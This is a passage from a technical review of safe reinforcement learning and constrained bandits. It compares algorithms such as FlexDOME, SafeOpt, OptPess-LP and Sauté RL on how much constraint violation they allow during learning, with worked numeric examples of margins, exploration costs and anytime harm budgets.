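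When the learner has to discover rewards and harms, this method requires a known, strictly safe policy, which the learner first repeats to gather data. In the five-state problem, with a safety margin of 0.5 and a middle value for the method's free parameter, this phase takes about 1.25 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each later episode also requires solving a harder optimisation problem than in the plain price method.

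Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, use a penalty weight with only two values. It is zero if the current policy appears to meet the limit and $(H+1)/\rho$ if not, where $\rho$ is the largest margin by which any policy can meet the limit. In the two-action example the higher weight is 20, so exceeding the limit by 0.01 adds 0.01 in reward and 0.2 in penalty. The weight depends on the current policy instead of building up over many episodes, which removes the delay that causes the large swings. The method requires the value of $\rho$ but not a known safe policy. For the five-state problem, the bound on violation falls below the largest possible violation only after about two million episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

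Neither theorem guarantees that the final policy is safe. Work on this "last-iterate" problem has advanced quickly. When the CMDP is known, Müller and colleagues' 2024 method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^{10}$ updates to bring the final policy within $\epsilon$ of the best reward and of the limit. Lu and colleagues reduce this to $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, this cuts the number of updates from 10 billion to about 3,200, ignoring constants. When the learner has to explore, *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) lowers the number of episodes from order $1/\epsilon^{14}$ to order $1/\epsilon^{6}$ and extends such guarantees to problems with very many states. These results suit a designer who trains in a simulator and deploys only the last policy, but they put no useful limit on the harm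 done in earlier episodes.

### A margin that shrinks slowly

In the regularised example, tightening the allowance from 0.1 to about 0.09 would bring the resting point back to 0.1. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) builds on this idea with FlexDOME, an algorithm that combines regularisation with a safety margin that starts large and shrinks as the learner gathers data.

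Earlier work on weak violation used margins too, but there the sum of all the margins only had to cover the sum of all the errors. Strong violation requires the margin to cover the error in each episode separately. Let $m_t$ be the margin in episode $t$, $E_t$ a bound on the effect of the policy's distance from its regularised target, and $\Xi$ the amount by which some policy can meet the original limit with room to spare. After an initial phase, Zuo and colleagues prove

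$$\text{excess}_t \le \max\Big(0,\ E_t + \frac{4H}{\Xi}\tau_t - m_t\Big),$$

$$\text{reward loss}_t \le E_t + H\ln(A)\,\tau_t + \frac{H}{\Xi}\,m_t,$$

where $A$ is the number of actions. The margin reduces the first bound and increases the second.

The error $E_t$ has three parts. The effect of the starting point shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$, the error from taking finite steps like $t^{-1/3}$, and the error from limited data like $t^{-1/6}$, up to logarithms. The regularisation strength $\tau_t$ also falls like $t^{-1/6}$. FlexDOME's margin shrinks at the same rate, multiplied by a logarithmic factor and a constant that are large enough for the margin to cover the error. The bound on the excess is therefore zero in late episodes, and total strong violation stays constant up to logarithms.

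The margin must shrink so slowly that halving it takes 64 times as many episodes, ignoring the logarithm. The learner gives up reward in proportion to the margin, so its strong regret is of order $T^{5/6}$. The table compares FlexDOME with five other methods, including UOpt-RPGPD, a regularised algorithm that Kitamura and colleagues published in 2024, and the method in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025), which also covers costs that an opponent chooses. The numbers in brackets are for a million episodes and ignore constants and logarithms.

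| Method | Strong regret | Strong violation | Guarantee for the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | $T^{1/2}$ (1,000) | $T^{1/2}$ (1,000) | no |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | $T^{1/2}$ (1,000) | $T^{1/2}$ (1,000) | no |
| *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* | $T^{1/2}$ (1,000) | $T^{1/2}$ (1,000) | no |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | $T^{0.93}$ (380,000) | $T^{0.93}$ (380,000) | yes |
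| UOpt-RPGPD | $T^{6/7}$ (139,000) | $T^{6/7}$ (139,000) | yes |
| FlexDOME | $T^{5/6}$ (100,000) | constant | yes |

FlexDOME's regret of 100,000 is a hundred times that of the first three methods. Its constant violation sounds much better than their 1,000, but the constant is enormous. At first the margin may be so large that no policy can meet the tightened limit, and the proof simply assumes the worst possible violation, $H$, in each of these episodes. The length of this phase is of order

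$$(H^3 C_B)^3\,\big(\ln(H^3 C_B)\big)^{3/2},$$

where $C_B$ depends on the size of the problem. With only five steps per episode, and even with $C_B = 1$, the formula gives about 20 million episodes. The theorem therefore permits the maximum harm in every one of the first 20 million episodes, provided that almost none follows.

The margin doesn't protect the first episode, because it affects the policy only through later changes in the Lagrange multiplier. FlexDOME starts with a multiplier of zero and a policy that picks every action with equal probability. The algorithm needs no safe policy in advance, but it uses $\Xi$ to set the multiplier's upper limit.

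In simulations with 20 states, five actions and five steps, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by $10^{-5}$ because it was too conservative. FlexDOME then had almost no constraint violation, while the plain primal-dual method and UOpt-RPGPD both oscillated and accumulated more violation. With a fixed threshold, FlexDOME earned slightly less reward than UOpt-RPGPD. Removing the regularisation brought back the oscillation. These results suggest that a small margin is enough on small random problems, but the theorem doesn't cover a margin reduced this much.

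Zuo and colleagues mention automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches of a threshold can cause irreversible harm. Even strong violation is a poor measure for that use, because it doesn't account for when the breaches occur and includes only each policy's expected cost.

### How long does each violation last?

Averaging cost over the steps of an episode can hide how long violations last, so a different measure is needed, such as the longest unbroken run of costly steps. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) compare two simulated paths with similar total costs, one with a longest run of eight steps and the other three. They consider long violations more harmful than occasional short ones, and less useful for learning because the learner can locate the boundary from short crossings.

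Eckel and colleagues' metric is the expected maximum of consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, it divides the longest run of costly steps by the episode's length. It then takes the highest of these values in each batch of episodes and averages over batches. The researchers average only the worst tenth of the batches, and they calculate EMCC separately for each third of training so that safer later episodes cannot hide a dangerous start. Because EMCC uses the costs that actually occurred, it also counts rare bad episodes.

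Five algorithms were tested on tasks that included Circle2D, in which an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step in the circle's forbidden part. Episodes last 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5. On the hardest version, CPO and WCSAC had the same average cost over all of training, 0.11 per step. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, which correspond to 10 and 25 costly steps in a row. WCSAC had the longer violations even though its constraint is stricter, limiting the average cost of the worst half of outcomes rather than of all outcomes.

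The final policies gave the opposite ranking. WCSAC's had almost no cost, while CPO's had a cost of 8.28, well above the limit. A designer who looked only at the final policies would prefer WCSAC, even though its violations during training lasted longer.

For CPO and TRPO-Lag, the two algorithms that learn only from fresh data, EMCC generally fell during training, so their longest violations came early. On a hopping-robot task, TRPO-Lag's EMCC fell from 0.85 in the first third of training to 0.24 in the last. EMCC showed no clear trend for the algorithms that reuse old data, and for one of them, SAC-Lag, it rose from 0.61 to 0.97 on the same task. The comparison between the two groups is uneven because each batch contained at least ten episodes for the fresh-data algorithms and one for the others, and the maximum of ten values tends to be higher than a single value. Each result is also an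 average of only three runs.

A policy with a low EMCC can still be unsafe. On the harder Circle2D tasks, TRPO-Lag settled on a direct route through the forbidden area. It spent about nine steps there in every episode, for a steady EMCC of about 0.19 and a cost of 9, almost twice the limit. Eckel and colleagues therefore read EMCC together with expected cost. EMCC is also divided by episode length, so a value of 0.2 means 10 consecutive costly steps in a 50-step episode but 200 in a 1,000-step episode.

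## Can a learner be safe in every round from the first?

The learners described so far find the limit at least partly by crossing it. A learner can avoid this if it starts from an action known to be safe and tries others only once its data show that they are safe too. Much of the work on safe bandits uses this method (a bandit problem is one in which the learner chooses among actions and its choices do not change the situation it faces next). Each round has four steps:

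1. The learner estimates every action's harm from the readings so far.
2. It adds a margin for error, which gives a pessimistic estimate.
3. Among the actions whose pessimistic estimate is within the limit, it takes the one that looks most rewarding.
4. It records the new reading. The margin for error shrinks, and the set of permitted actions usually grows.

Suppose harm equals an unknown slope times the action, reward equals the action, and the limit on harm is 1. The learner knows that the slope is between 0.5 and 2. The true slope is 1, so the best safe action is 1. Measurements of harm have a standard deviation of 0.5.

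In round 1 the slope could be 2, so the learner can go no higher than 0.5. After $n$ readings at that action, the standard error of the estimated slope $\hat\theta$ is $0.5/(0.5\sqrt{n}) = 1/\sqrt{n}$. With a margin of three standard errors, the highest permitted action is

$$x = \frac{1}{\hat\theta + 3/\sqrt{n}}.$$

If the estimate is exactly right, this is $1/1.3$ (about 0.77) after 100 readings and $1/1.1$ (about 0.91) after 900. The first nine readings change nothing because they leave the pessimistic slope at 2 or higher.

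The learner does better if it raises its action as soon as it can. Larger actions cause more harm while the noise stays the same, so their readings are more informative. A learner that always takes the highest permitted action reaches about 0.83 after 100 rounds and 0.95 after 900. It gives up about 29 units of reward in the first 100 rounds and 310 over 10,000, but it avoids the primal-dual learner's early burst of harm.

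### Why the margin has to be wider

A margin of three standard errors is too small in about 0.13% of single checks. But the learner relies on a new estimate in every round, and it can choose an action above the limit whenever the pessimistic slope falls below 1. If the learner takes all its readings at 0.5 and recalculates after each one, the chance of at least one such error in 10,000 rounds is roughly 5%, and this chance approaches 1 as the run gets longer.

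A designer can divide the permitted probability of error among the rounds, as in the confidence sequence described earlier. For 95% confidence over the whole run, the margin is then 4.5 standard errors after 100 readings and 5.4 after 900.

Safe linear bandits, in which harm and reward are unknown linear functions of the action, need a bound that also stays valid when earlier readings determine the next action. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, use one that in a single dimension comes to

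$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le \frac{R\sqrt{\ln\big((1+nL^2/\lambda)/\delta\big)} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,S}{\sqrt{\lambda + \sum_s x_s^2}}.$$

Here $R$ is the size of the noise, $L$ the largest action, $S$ the largest possible slope and $\delta$ the permitted error over the whole run. The constant $\lambda$ stabilises the estimate by pulling it slightly towards zero. The table gives the highest permitted action for $\lambda = 1$ and $L = S = 2$ when all readings come from action 0.5 and their errors cancel.

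| Margin for error | After 100 readings | After 900 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard errors, valid for one check | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Error divided among rounds, 95% over the run | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Linear-bandit bound, 95% over the run | 0.61 | 0.81 |

All three margins protect against errors in the estimated average harm, not against variation in harm itself. Suppose the action is a drug dose, and harm per unit of dose varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.5. A dose of 0.91 then puts about 42% of patients over the limit, even though average harm is below it. Dragazis and Pacchiano add a second margin for this variation. With a 5% risk per patient, their formula caps the dose at 0.45, even if the learner's estimate of the slope is exact.

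### What the learner must know in round 1

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) write in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* that knowing a safe action is "absolutely necessary" if the constraint applies from the first round. In the example, if the slope could be any size, every positive action might break the limit, and the learner would have no readings yet to rule this out. Because the slope is known to be at most 2, an action of 0.5 is a safe start. Amani and colleagues similarly derive a whole set of safe starting actions from a bound on the unknown parameters.

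Dragazis and Pacchiano's learner can start from a dose of zero. But giving everyone that dose would reveal nothing about toxicity, so the learner also needs some positive doses that are safe from the start. Given only that the slope is at most 2, their formula permits doses up to 0.31.

The learner must also be able to learn about one action from trying another. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that if the choices are unrelated drugs, readings from the safe drug give no information about the others. No learner can then try another drug and guarantee beforehand that it is within the limit. A limit on harm averaged over the learner's random choice is easier to meet. If the limit is 0.5, the safe drug has a harm of 0.2 and an untested drug has a harm of at most 1, the learner may give the untested drug to a random 37.5% of patients, though those patients still receive the full dose.

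When treatments can be combined, the learner can add a small amount of an unknown treatment to a known one. In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2020) require the expected reward to stay at or above a floor in every round, and they give the learner a baseline action whose known reward is above that floor. They call the difference between the baseline reward and the floor an "exploration budget". Suppose the baseline treatment has a benefit of 0.8, the floor is 0.7, and a new treatment might have no benefit. A combination can then contain up to one eighth of the new treatment. If the floor were 0.8, the learner could not safely add any of it.

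In *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020), the floor is a fixed fraction of the baseline's reward. Their algorithm plays the baseline, mixed with some random exploration, in only about $\log T$ of $T$ rounds, compared with Khezeli and Bitar's bound of order $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants, that is 9 rounds instead of 100 in a run of 10,000. A floor on reward is easier to respect than a limit on harm because the most rewarding action always meets the floor. Under a limit on harm, the best safe action often lies exactly at the limit, so a learner that estimates harm pessimistically excludes it longest.

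### What does caution cost?

Amani and colleagues' learner first takes random actions from the starting set, then expands the set. If the best safe action is below the limit by a known amount, regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms. If that action lies at the limit, as in the example, their regret bound is of order $T^{2/3}$. Moradipari and colleagues later described a modified version of their own algorithm that achieves order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ in this setting.

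Pacchiano and colleagues' learner receives a noisy reading of harm as well as reward. In $d$ dimensions, its regret is of order

$$\Big(1 + \frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\Big)\, d\sqrt{T},$$

up to logarithms, where $\tau$ is the limit, and $r_0$ and $c_0$ are the reward and harm of the known safe action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without the constraint, the factor in brackets would be 1.

This factor arises because the learner can give a promising action only part of the weight in a mixture with the safe action. Suppose the limit is 0.5, the safe action has a harm of 0.2, and the pessimistic estimate for the best action is 0.8. An equal mixture has a pessimistic harm of exactly 0.5, so the learner can put at most half the weight on the best action. If the safe action's harm were 0.4, it could put only a quarter of the weight there. The algorithm adds a large bonus for uncertain rewards, which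 leads the learner to choose such mixtures, and the resulting observations reduce the uncertainty about the best action. The method requires every mixture of the safe action with another action to be available.

If the safe action has a reward of 0.5, the factor is 6 when its harm is 0.1 below the limit and 51 when it is 0.01 below. Some of this increase is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues' lower bound implies that when this gap is 0.01 and there are a million rounds, every algorithm has a regret of at least 238 on some problem. The bound grows with the inverse square of the gap, but they leave open whether that is the true rate. A designer therefore gains from starting with an action well below the limit, even though the first actions earn less.

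### Better actions out of reach

SafeOpt extends the method to nonlinear harm functions. It represents each unknown function by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error at every point. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which uses SafeOpt to tune robots, also assumes a bound on how fast safety can change between settings. If a setting is at least 0.4 inside the safety limit, and safety changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, every setting within 0.2 of it is safe. The algorithm tests the most uncertain setting among those that might be best or might enlarge the safe set.

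The user has to supply a safe starting set and choose the width of the confidence bounds, as *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) describes. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the largest reachable safe set as everything the learner could eventually classify as safe by repeatedly expanding from its starting point.

This set can be much smaller than the true safe set. *BOATS* (2024), a paper on controlling oscillations caused by heat and sound, demonstrates SafeOpt on a problem with two safe regions, one from 0.5 to 9 and one from 12.5 to 15, where the best setting overall is 14. When SafeOpt starts in the lower region, it finds the best setting in that region but never reaches 14, because it would have to test unsafe settings on the way.

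*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids this dependence on the starting point by requiring a richer starting set. It also notes that SafeOpt's theorem guarantees convergence to the best reachable setting but does not limit the reward lost in getting there. The robot-learning method in *GoSafe* (2021) also tests settings outside the known safe set, and stops an experiment early if the robot's state reaches the edge of the region known to be safe. Even so, its theorem guarantees the global optimum only if that optimum is safely reachable, and some actions, such as a single injection, cannot be stopped early.

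Safe actions can also reveal too little. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) gives the example of a device with a fixed reserve of heat tolerance. A command $u$ between 0 and 1 earns a reward of $u$ and uses up $\theta u^2$ of the reserve. The slope $\theta$ is 0 if the device is healthy and 1 if it is worn, and the controller sees only $\theta u$ plus noise. Suppose the reserve is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 rounds, a healthy device could earn 10,000 by running at full power. A worn device could earn at most 141, because the squares of its commands can total at most 2.

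The squares of the commands also determine how much the controller learns. The controller collects at most 1 nat of evidence (a unit based on natural logarithms) before it exceeds what a worn device can tolerate. Saligrama allows a violation probability of $1/T^2$, which requires about $2\ln T$ nats of evidence, or 18 nats for 10,000 rounds. By Saligrama's inequality, a controller this safe has at most about a 7% chance of moving to higher power on a healthy device. This limit falls to about 4% for a million rounds, so a longer run does not help, and regret grows in proportion to $T$.

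In the example with the unknown slope, by contrast, the learner can repeat action 0.5 any number of times and learn something each time. Saligrama's own example of successful learning is a braking system, where maximal braking is both safe and informative, and regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

### Safe policies in changing states

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies pessimism to whole policies in a CMDP. Its OptPess-LP algorithm requires a strictly safe policy and, in its basic form, that policy's expected cost $c_0$. At first, the pessimistic estimate of even this policy's cost exceeds the limit $\tau$, so the learner repeats the policy until the estimate falls below $(\tau + c_0)/2$, halfway between the true cost and the limit. Before each later episode, the learner solves a linear program to find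 the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit.

With high probability, no policy breaks the limit in any episode, and regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms. The initial phase can be very long. It takes about 1.6 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, in the problem with five states, five actions, five steps and a gap of 0.5 between the safe policy's cost and the limit. "Zero violation" also refers to expected cost, so the delivery robot that spends every tenth episode among pedestrians could satisfy it.

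OptPess-PrimalDual, an algorithm by Liu and colleagues, is for a designer who knows that a strictly safe policy exists and how much harm it causes, but not which policy it is. It uses an optimistic estimate of harm, a Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero and a safety margin that shrinks over time. Total violation stays below a constant that doesn't depend on the number of episodes, but safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in this total. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the violations happen in the initial episodes.

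The constant is too large to be very reassuring, because the proof allows the maximum violation in every episode until the margin has shrunk to half the gap. In the five-state problem, the prescribed margin takes about 5.7 billion episodes to shrink that far at 95% confidence. Liu and colleagues can therefore guarantee much more about the early episodes when one safe policy is known in advance.

### Projection when the limit is visible in advance

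A learner that can calculate the consequences of its next action can be safe without exploring. It can propose any action and then move to the nearest one that is safe in the current round. Vaze and Sinha's projection method broke the limit only because the learner did not see each constraint until after it had acted.

Zhang and Mo (2026), in *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning*, use this for sensors that share a wireless link. A sensor's age of information is the time since the controller last received fresh data from it, and every sensor has a deadline $D$ that its age $A$ must not exceed. Before dividing up the link, the controller observes all ages and the state of the channel. If the division refreshes a fraction $s$ of a sensor's information, its next age is $1 + (1-s)A$. The deadline therefore requires

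$$s \ge \frac{A + 1 - D}{A}.$$

A sensor whose age and deadline are both 6 needs a refresh of at least one sixth. The controller projects its proposal onto the divisions that meet all these requirements, then uses the observed loss to improve its next proposal. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ compared with any fixed division that is safe in every round.

In simulations with four sensors, 1,000 rounds and a channel designed to lead learners into missing deadlines, the projection method missed none. A drift-plus-penalty algorithm missed a deadline in 1.65% of rounds, but its total cost was 7,950, compared with 20,075 for the projection method. The regret bound does not reflect this difference in cost because it compares the learner only with fixed divisions that never miss a deadline.

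The guarantee has three weak points. First, earlier choices and a bad channel can leave no safe way to divide the link, and then the controller can only minimise the damage. Second, the formula treats the link as perfectly divisible. If two sensors each have an age of 2 and a deadline of 2, giving half the link to each keeps both on time, but sending one whole packet leaves the other sensor at age 3. Third, small errors in carrying out the division matter because the projected action often lies exactly at the limit. In a separate simulation, errors of size 0.005 caused misses in 47% of rounds. A safety margin proportional to the largest error brought this back to zero.

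### A wrong or outdated model

A learner can use readings at one action to predict harm at another only through a model that connects the two. Suppose harm in the slope example equals the action up to 0.8 and then rises five times as fast. A learner that moves from 0.5 to 0.91 after 900 readings causes a harm of about 1.35, and it could not have predicted this from its readings. SafeOpt does not assume a straight line, but it fails in the same way if safety changes faster than its assumptions allow.

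Drift can produce a long series of violations even if the model was right at first. Suppose the learner has just moved to 0.91 when the slope rises from 1 to 1.5. Harm jumps to 1.36. The new readings show this, but the learner averages them with 900 old ones, and its margin for error is valid only if the slope is constant. If it keeps taking the highest permitted action, harm falls to within 5% of the limit after about 1,300 rounds but stays above it for roughly 11,600. The original action of 0.5 would have remained safe throughout.

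Discarding old data shortens this phase. A learner that uses only its latest 100 readings gets back within the limit in at most 100 rounds if the errors average out. But its margin for error then stops shrinking, so with a constant slope of 1, it settles at an action of about 0.85 and loses 0.15 units of reward in every round from then on.

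## Can a total harm budget be respected at every moment?

Small harms can add up even if every round stays within its limit. When the total matters, as with the radiation a patient receives over a course of treatment, a designer can use McMahan and Zhu's anytime constraint, which requires accumulated cost to stay within a fixed budget $B$ at every step with certainty. A policy that doesn't keep track of its accumulated cost can meet this constraint only by giving up some, and sometimes all, of the reward.

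### Why the policy must know what it has spent

McMahan and Zhu prove this with a two-step example. Suppose the harm budget is 10. The first step causes either 10 or 0 units of harm with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent can either do nothing or take an action that earns a reward of 100 and causes 10 units of harm.

A policy whose choice depends on the first cost can take the action only if that cost was 0. Its total cost then never exceeds 10, and its average reward is 50. A policy that doesn't use the first cost takes the action with the same probability $p$ in both cases, so its total cost is 20 with probability $p/2$. It is certain to stay within the budget only if $p = 0$, in which case it earns no reward.

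If the budget applies only to expected cost, $p$ can be one half, because $5 + 10p$ is then 10. This policy also earns 50 on average, but its total cost is 20 in a quarter of runs. Lowering the limit on expected cost to 5 would prevent these overruns, but only by forcing $p$ to 0.

Overspending under an expected budget has no upper limit, as a change to the example shows. Suppose the first step is now an optional gamble that earns 60 and has a 1% chance of costing 500. Its expected cost is 5. The best policy under an expected budget of 10 takes the gamble, then takes the second action half of the time, and earns 110 on average, but in one run in a hundred it spends at least 500. A policy under the anytime constraint skips the gamble and earns 100. The gamble's expected cost would still be 5 if it instead had a 0.01% chance of costing 50,000.

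A limit on the probability of overspending also does nothing to limit further spending in a run that has already exceeded the budget, because that spending doesn't raise the probability.

### Adding the spent budget to the state

The remedy is to treat the amount spent as part of the agent's situation. McMahan and Zhu build the enlarged problem forwards and then solve it backwards:

1. Start with the initial state and nothing spent.
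2. For each combination of state and amount spent, keep only the actions whose largest possible cost still fits within the budget.
3. Add every combination of next state and new total that these actions can produce, and repeat until the last step.
4. Work backwards from the last step to find the most rewarding action for each combination, as in an ordinary problem without constraints.

The second instruction covers only the next step. It would allow a driver with two litres of fuel to take a road that uses one litre, even if every road out of the next town uses two and the driver would be stranded there. Working backwards identifies such dead ends and rules out the roads that lead to them.

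The best policy doesn't need to randomize, unlike the best policy under a limit on expected harm. A random policy is certain to stay within the budget only if every action it might choose stays within it, so the agent can always take the most rewarding of those actions.

The size of the enlarged problem depends on how many different totals can occur. If costs are whole numbers and the budget is 50, the total can take only the 51 values from 0 to 50. If costs are arbitrary decimals, every step can double the number of totals. In McMahan and Zhu's experiments, the exact method already took about a minute for 15 steps.

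### Why exact solutions are hard to compute

The doubling reflects a connection to the knapsack problem, which is to choose items of different values and weights so that their total value is as high as possible without exceeding a bag's capacity. Suppose the agent is offered one item per step, and the budget is the bag's capacity. Taking an item earns its value and uses up budget equal to its weight. A policy that stays within the budget is then a selection of items that fits in the bag, and the best policy is the best selection. Finding an optimal policy is therefore NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for every case would also solve a large family of problems that have no known efficient method.

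Two budgets make it hard even to find a policy that satisfies both. Suppose a patient needs six treatments, with burdens of 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, and a doctor can choose whether each one burdens the liver or the kidneys. The burdens total 10 and each organ can bear 5, so the doctor has to split them into two groups with equal sums, such as 3 + 2 and 1 + 1 + 2 + 1. This is easy for six small numbers but NP-hard for long lists of numbers with many digits. Settling for less reward doesn't help, because an algorithm that guaranteed even 1% of the best reward within both budgets would have to find such a split whenever one existed.

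Both proofs rely on harm values with many digits. When harm is a count of patients, the exact method is still practical for one or two budgets, since two budgets of 50 patients each give at most 2,601 combinations of totals.

With a single budget, approximation does help. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, reverses the problem by looking for the lowest-cost policy that reaches a given reward. The algorithm rounds rewards instead of costs, so the policy stays strictly within the budget and earns at most $\epsilon$ less than the best one. Its running time grows like $H^7S^5A/\epsilon^3$ for $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions. With ten steps, ten states, two actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about $2\times10^{15}$ operations, ignoring constants. McMahan also describes a faster variant.

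### What a small overrun restores

McMahan and Zhu get a much faster method by allowing the total harm to exceed the budget $B$ by up to $\epsilon$. They round each step's harm down to a multiple of $\epsilon/H$, so after $H$ steps the rounded total is at most $\epsilon$ below the true total. A policy that keeps the rounded total within $B$ therefore keeps the true total within $B + \epsilon$. The best such policy has at least as high a reward as any policy that meets the original budget, because every policy that meets the original budget also keeps the rounded total within $B$.

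With 100 steps, costs of up to 1 per step and a permitted overrun of 1, at most 10,002 different totals remain, instead of up to $2^{100}$. With two budgets, the maximum is about 100 million. In tests on random knapsack problems with one budget, the method solved 100-step problems in two seconds with a permitted overrun of 10%.

A designer who cannot accept any overrun can give the algorithm a budget of $B - \epsilon$. The total cost then stays within $B$, but the reward may fall sharply. If the only rewarding action has a cost of exactly 10, an algorithm with a budget of 9.9 earns nothing. In the example with two organs, lowering both budgets to 4.9 leaves no valid policy. McMahan and Zhu found almost no difference in reward between the two versions in their tests with up to 50 steps. However, the costs in those tests were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a single item would rarely decide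 the result.

*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends approximation with a small overrun to problems that combine a few limits of different kinds, such as one on expected cost and one that must hold with certainty. For a limit on expected cost, the agent can't rely only on the amount already spent, because other possible runs count too. It instead assigns a budget to each possible next state. If two next states are equally likely and 5 units remain, it may assign 0 to one and 10 to the other. Under a limit that must hold with certainty, neither could receive more than 5.

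### Learning within a budget

These methods are guaranteed to work only if the agent knows the most harm each action can cause. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to agents that have to learn how much harm their actions cause. It adds the remaining budget to the state and, once the budget falls below zero, replaces the ordinary reward at every step with a fixed penalty. Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can use this modified environment.

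Three algorithms learned to swing up a pendulum with a cost budget of 30, and each trained policy was tested 100 times. No run with the modified environment exceeded the budget, while versions that limited average cost sometimes did. Each algorithm had five policies and therefore 500 runs. If these runs are independent, seeing no failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.6%. On a harder navigation task, a few runs did exceed the budget.

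This is partly because the theorem requires an infinite penalty, which a computer can only approximate. On a double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of extreme runs, but raising it to 10,000 and 100,000 increased the number again, probably because such large penalties disrupted training.

Removing the remaining budget from the state made the policy on the double pendulum leave much of its budget unused and perform worse, as expected from the two-step example. The removal made little difference on the single pendulum, because every run started from nearly the same position and so had used a similar amount of budget by any given step.

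The trained policy may stay within the budget, but the agent learns to do so by exceeding it during training. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, try to reduce these violations by starting training with a small budget and raising it gradually, for example from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Two versions of the method adjust the budget automatically, lowering it when the agent exceeds it and raising it when the agent has plenty left. On the pendulum task, both led to fewer violations in training than a fixed budget. A burst of violations still occurred at the start, which Sootla and colleagues call inevitable for an agent with no prior model of its environment. McMahan and Zhu also leave open how an agent could learn a policy that stays within the budget without any violations during training.

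Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use "anytime" differently, to mean that the current policy is safe whenever training stops. With enough episodes per update, their method turns one safe policy into another with high probability. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) similarly requires the policy to meet limits on expected cost at every training iteration. A single run can still exceed those limits, and nothing caps the total cost across all training episodes.

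### Stopping when the budget is gone

Bandits with knapsacks do put a cap on the learning process itself. In each round, the learner chooses an action and then observes a reward and how much of each resource the action used. The process ends when a resource runs out. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (2013) proves that with $m$ actions and a best achievable total reward of $\mathrm{OPT}$, the learner loses at most about

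$$\sqrt{m}\left(\frac{\mathrm{OPT}}{\sqrt{B}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{OPT}}\right),$$

ignoring constants, logarithms and a smaller term. For two actions, the first part comes to 14% of the best reward when the budget is 100 and 1.4% when it is 10,000. A strict harm budget therefore leaves little room for learning.

Stopping early also reduces reward, so algorithms try to make the budget last. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) describes a best mixture of actions that uses at most $B/T$ of each resource per round on average. *Combinatorial Semi-Bandits with Knapsacks* (2017) gives an algorithm that plans cautiously enough for the budget to last until the final round with high probability.

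Whether the budget is a true cap depends on when the process stops. If a learner has used 49 of 50 units and the next action causes 10 units of harm, stopping after that action leaves a total of 59. McMahan and Zhu object that in models that stop only after an overrun, the agent keeps the reward it has earned, which gives it an incentive to take the unsafe action. A designer can prevent the overrun by stopping the process as soon as the remaining budget is smaller than the largest harm one round can cause.

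With this earlier stop, a learner respects the budget from the first round even if it knows nothing else about its actions. But the learner needs a harmless way to stop, which a drone in mid-flight doesn't have, and exact, prompt readings of harm. If a drug reaction takes ten rounds to appear, the learner has to count every recent dose as a reaction until its result arrives.

### A budget for each period

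Even a perfectly enforced total harm budget allows the learner to use all of it immediately. With a budget of 100 severe reactions, the dosing program may harm its first 100 patients, as long as it harms nobody afterwards. If a single round can use up the whole budget, the first round may do so.

Many learners discount later rewards. If a harmful action earns the same reward in every round, such a learner gains most by using up its harm budget as early as possible.

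Discounting the costs instead favours late harm, as in the dosing example. In the theory behind *Sauté RL*, the remaining budget grows with every harmless step. With a discount of 1% per step, an untouched budget of 50 becomes about 137 after 100 steps, which permits a larger burst of harm later. Sootla and colleagues turned this discount off for their method in the experiments.

McMahan and Zhu allow a different ceiling $U_k$ on the accumulated cost at each step $k$. The only change to the exact method is that it checks the ceiling for the current step. Approximation can become slower if the permitted overrun is a percentage, because the smallest ceiling determines how finely costs must be rounded. If ceilings rise from 1 to 100, the rounding has to be 100 times finer than for a single budget of 100.

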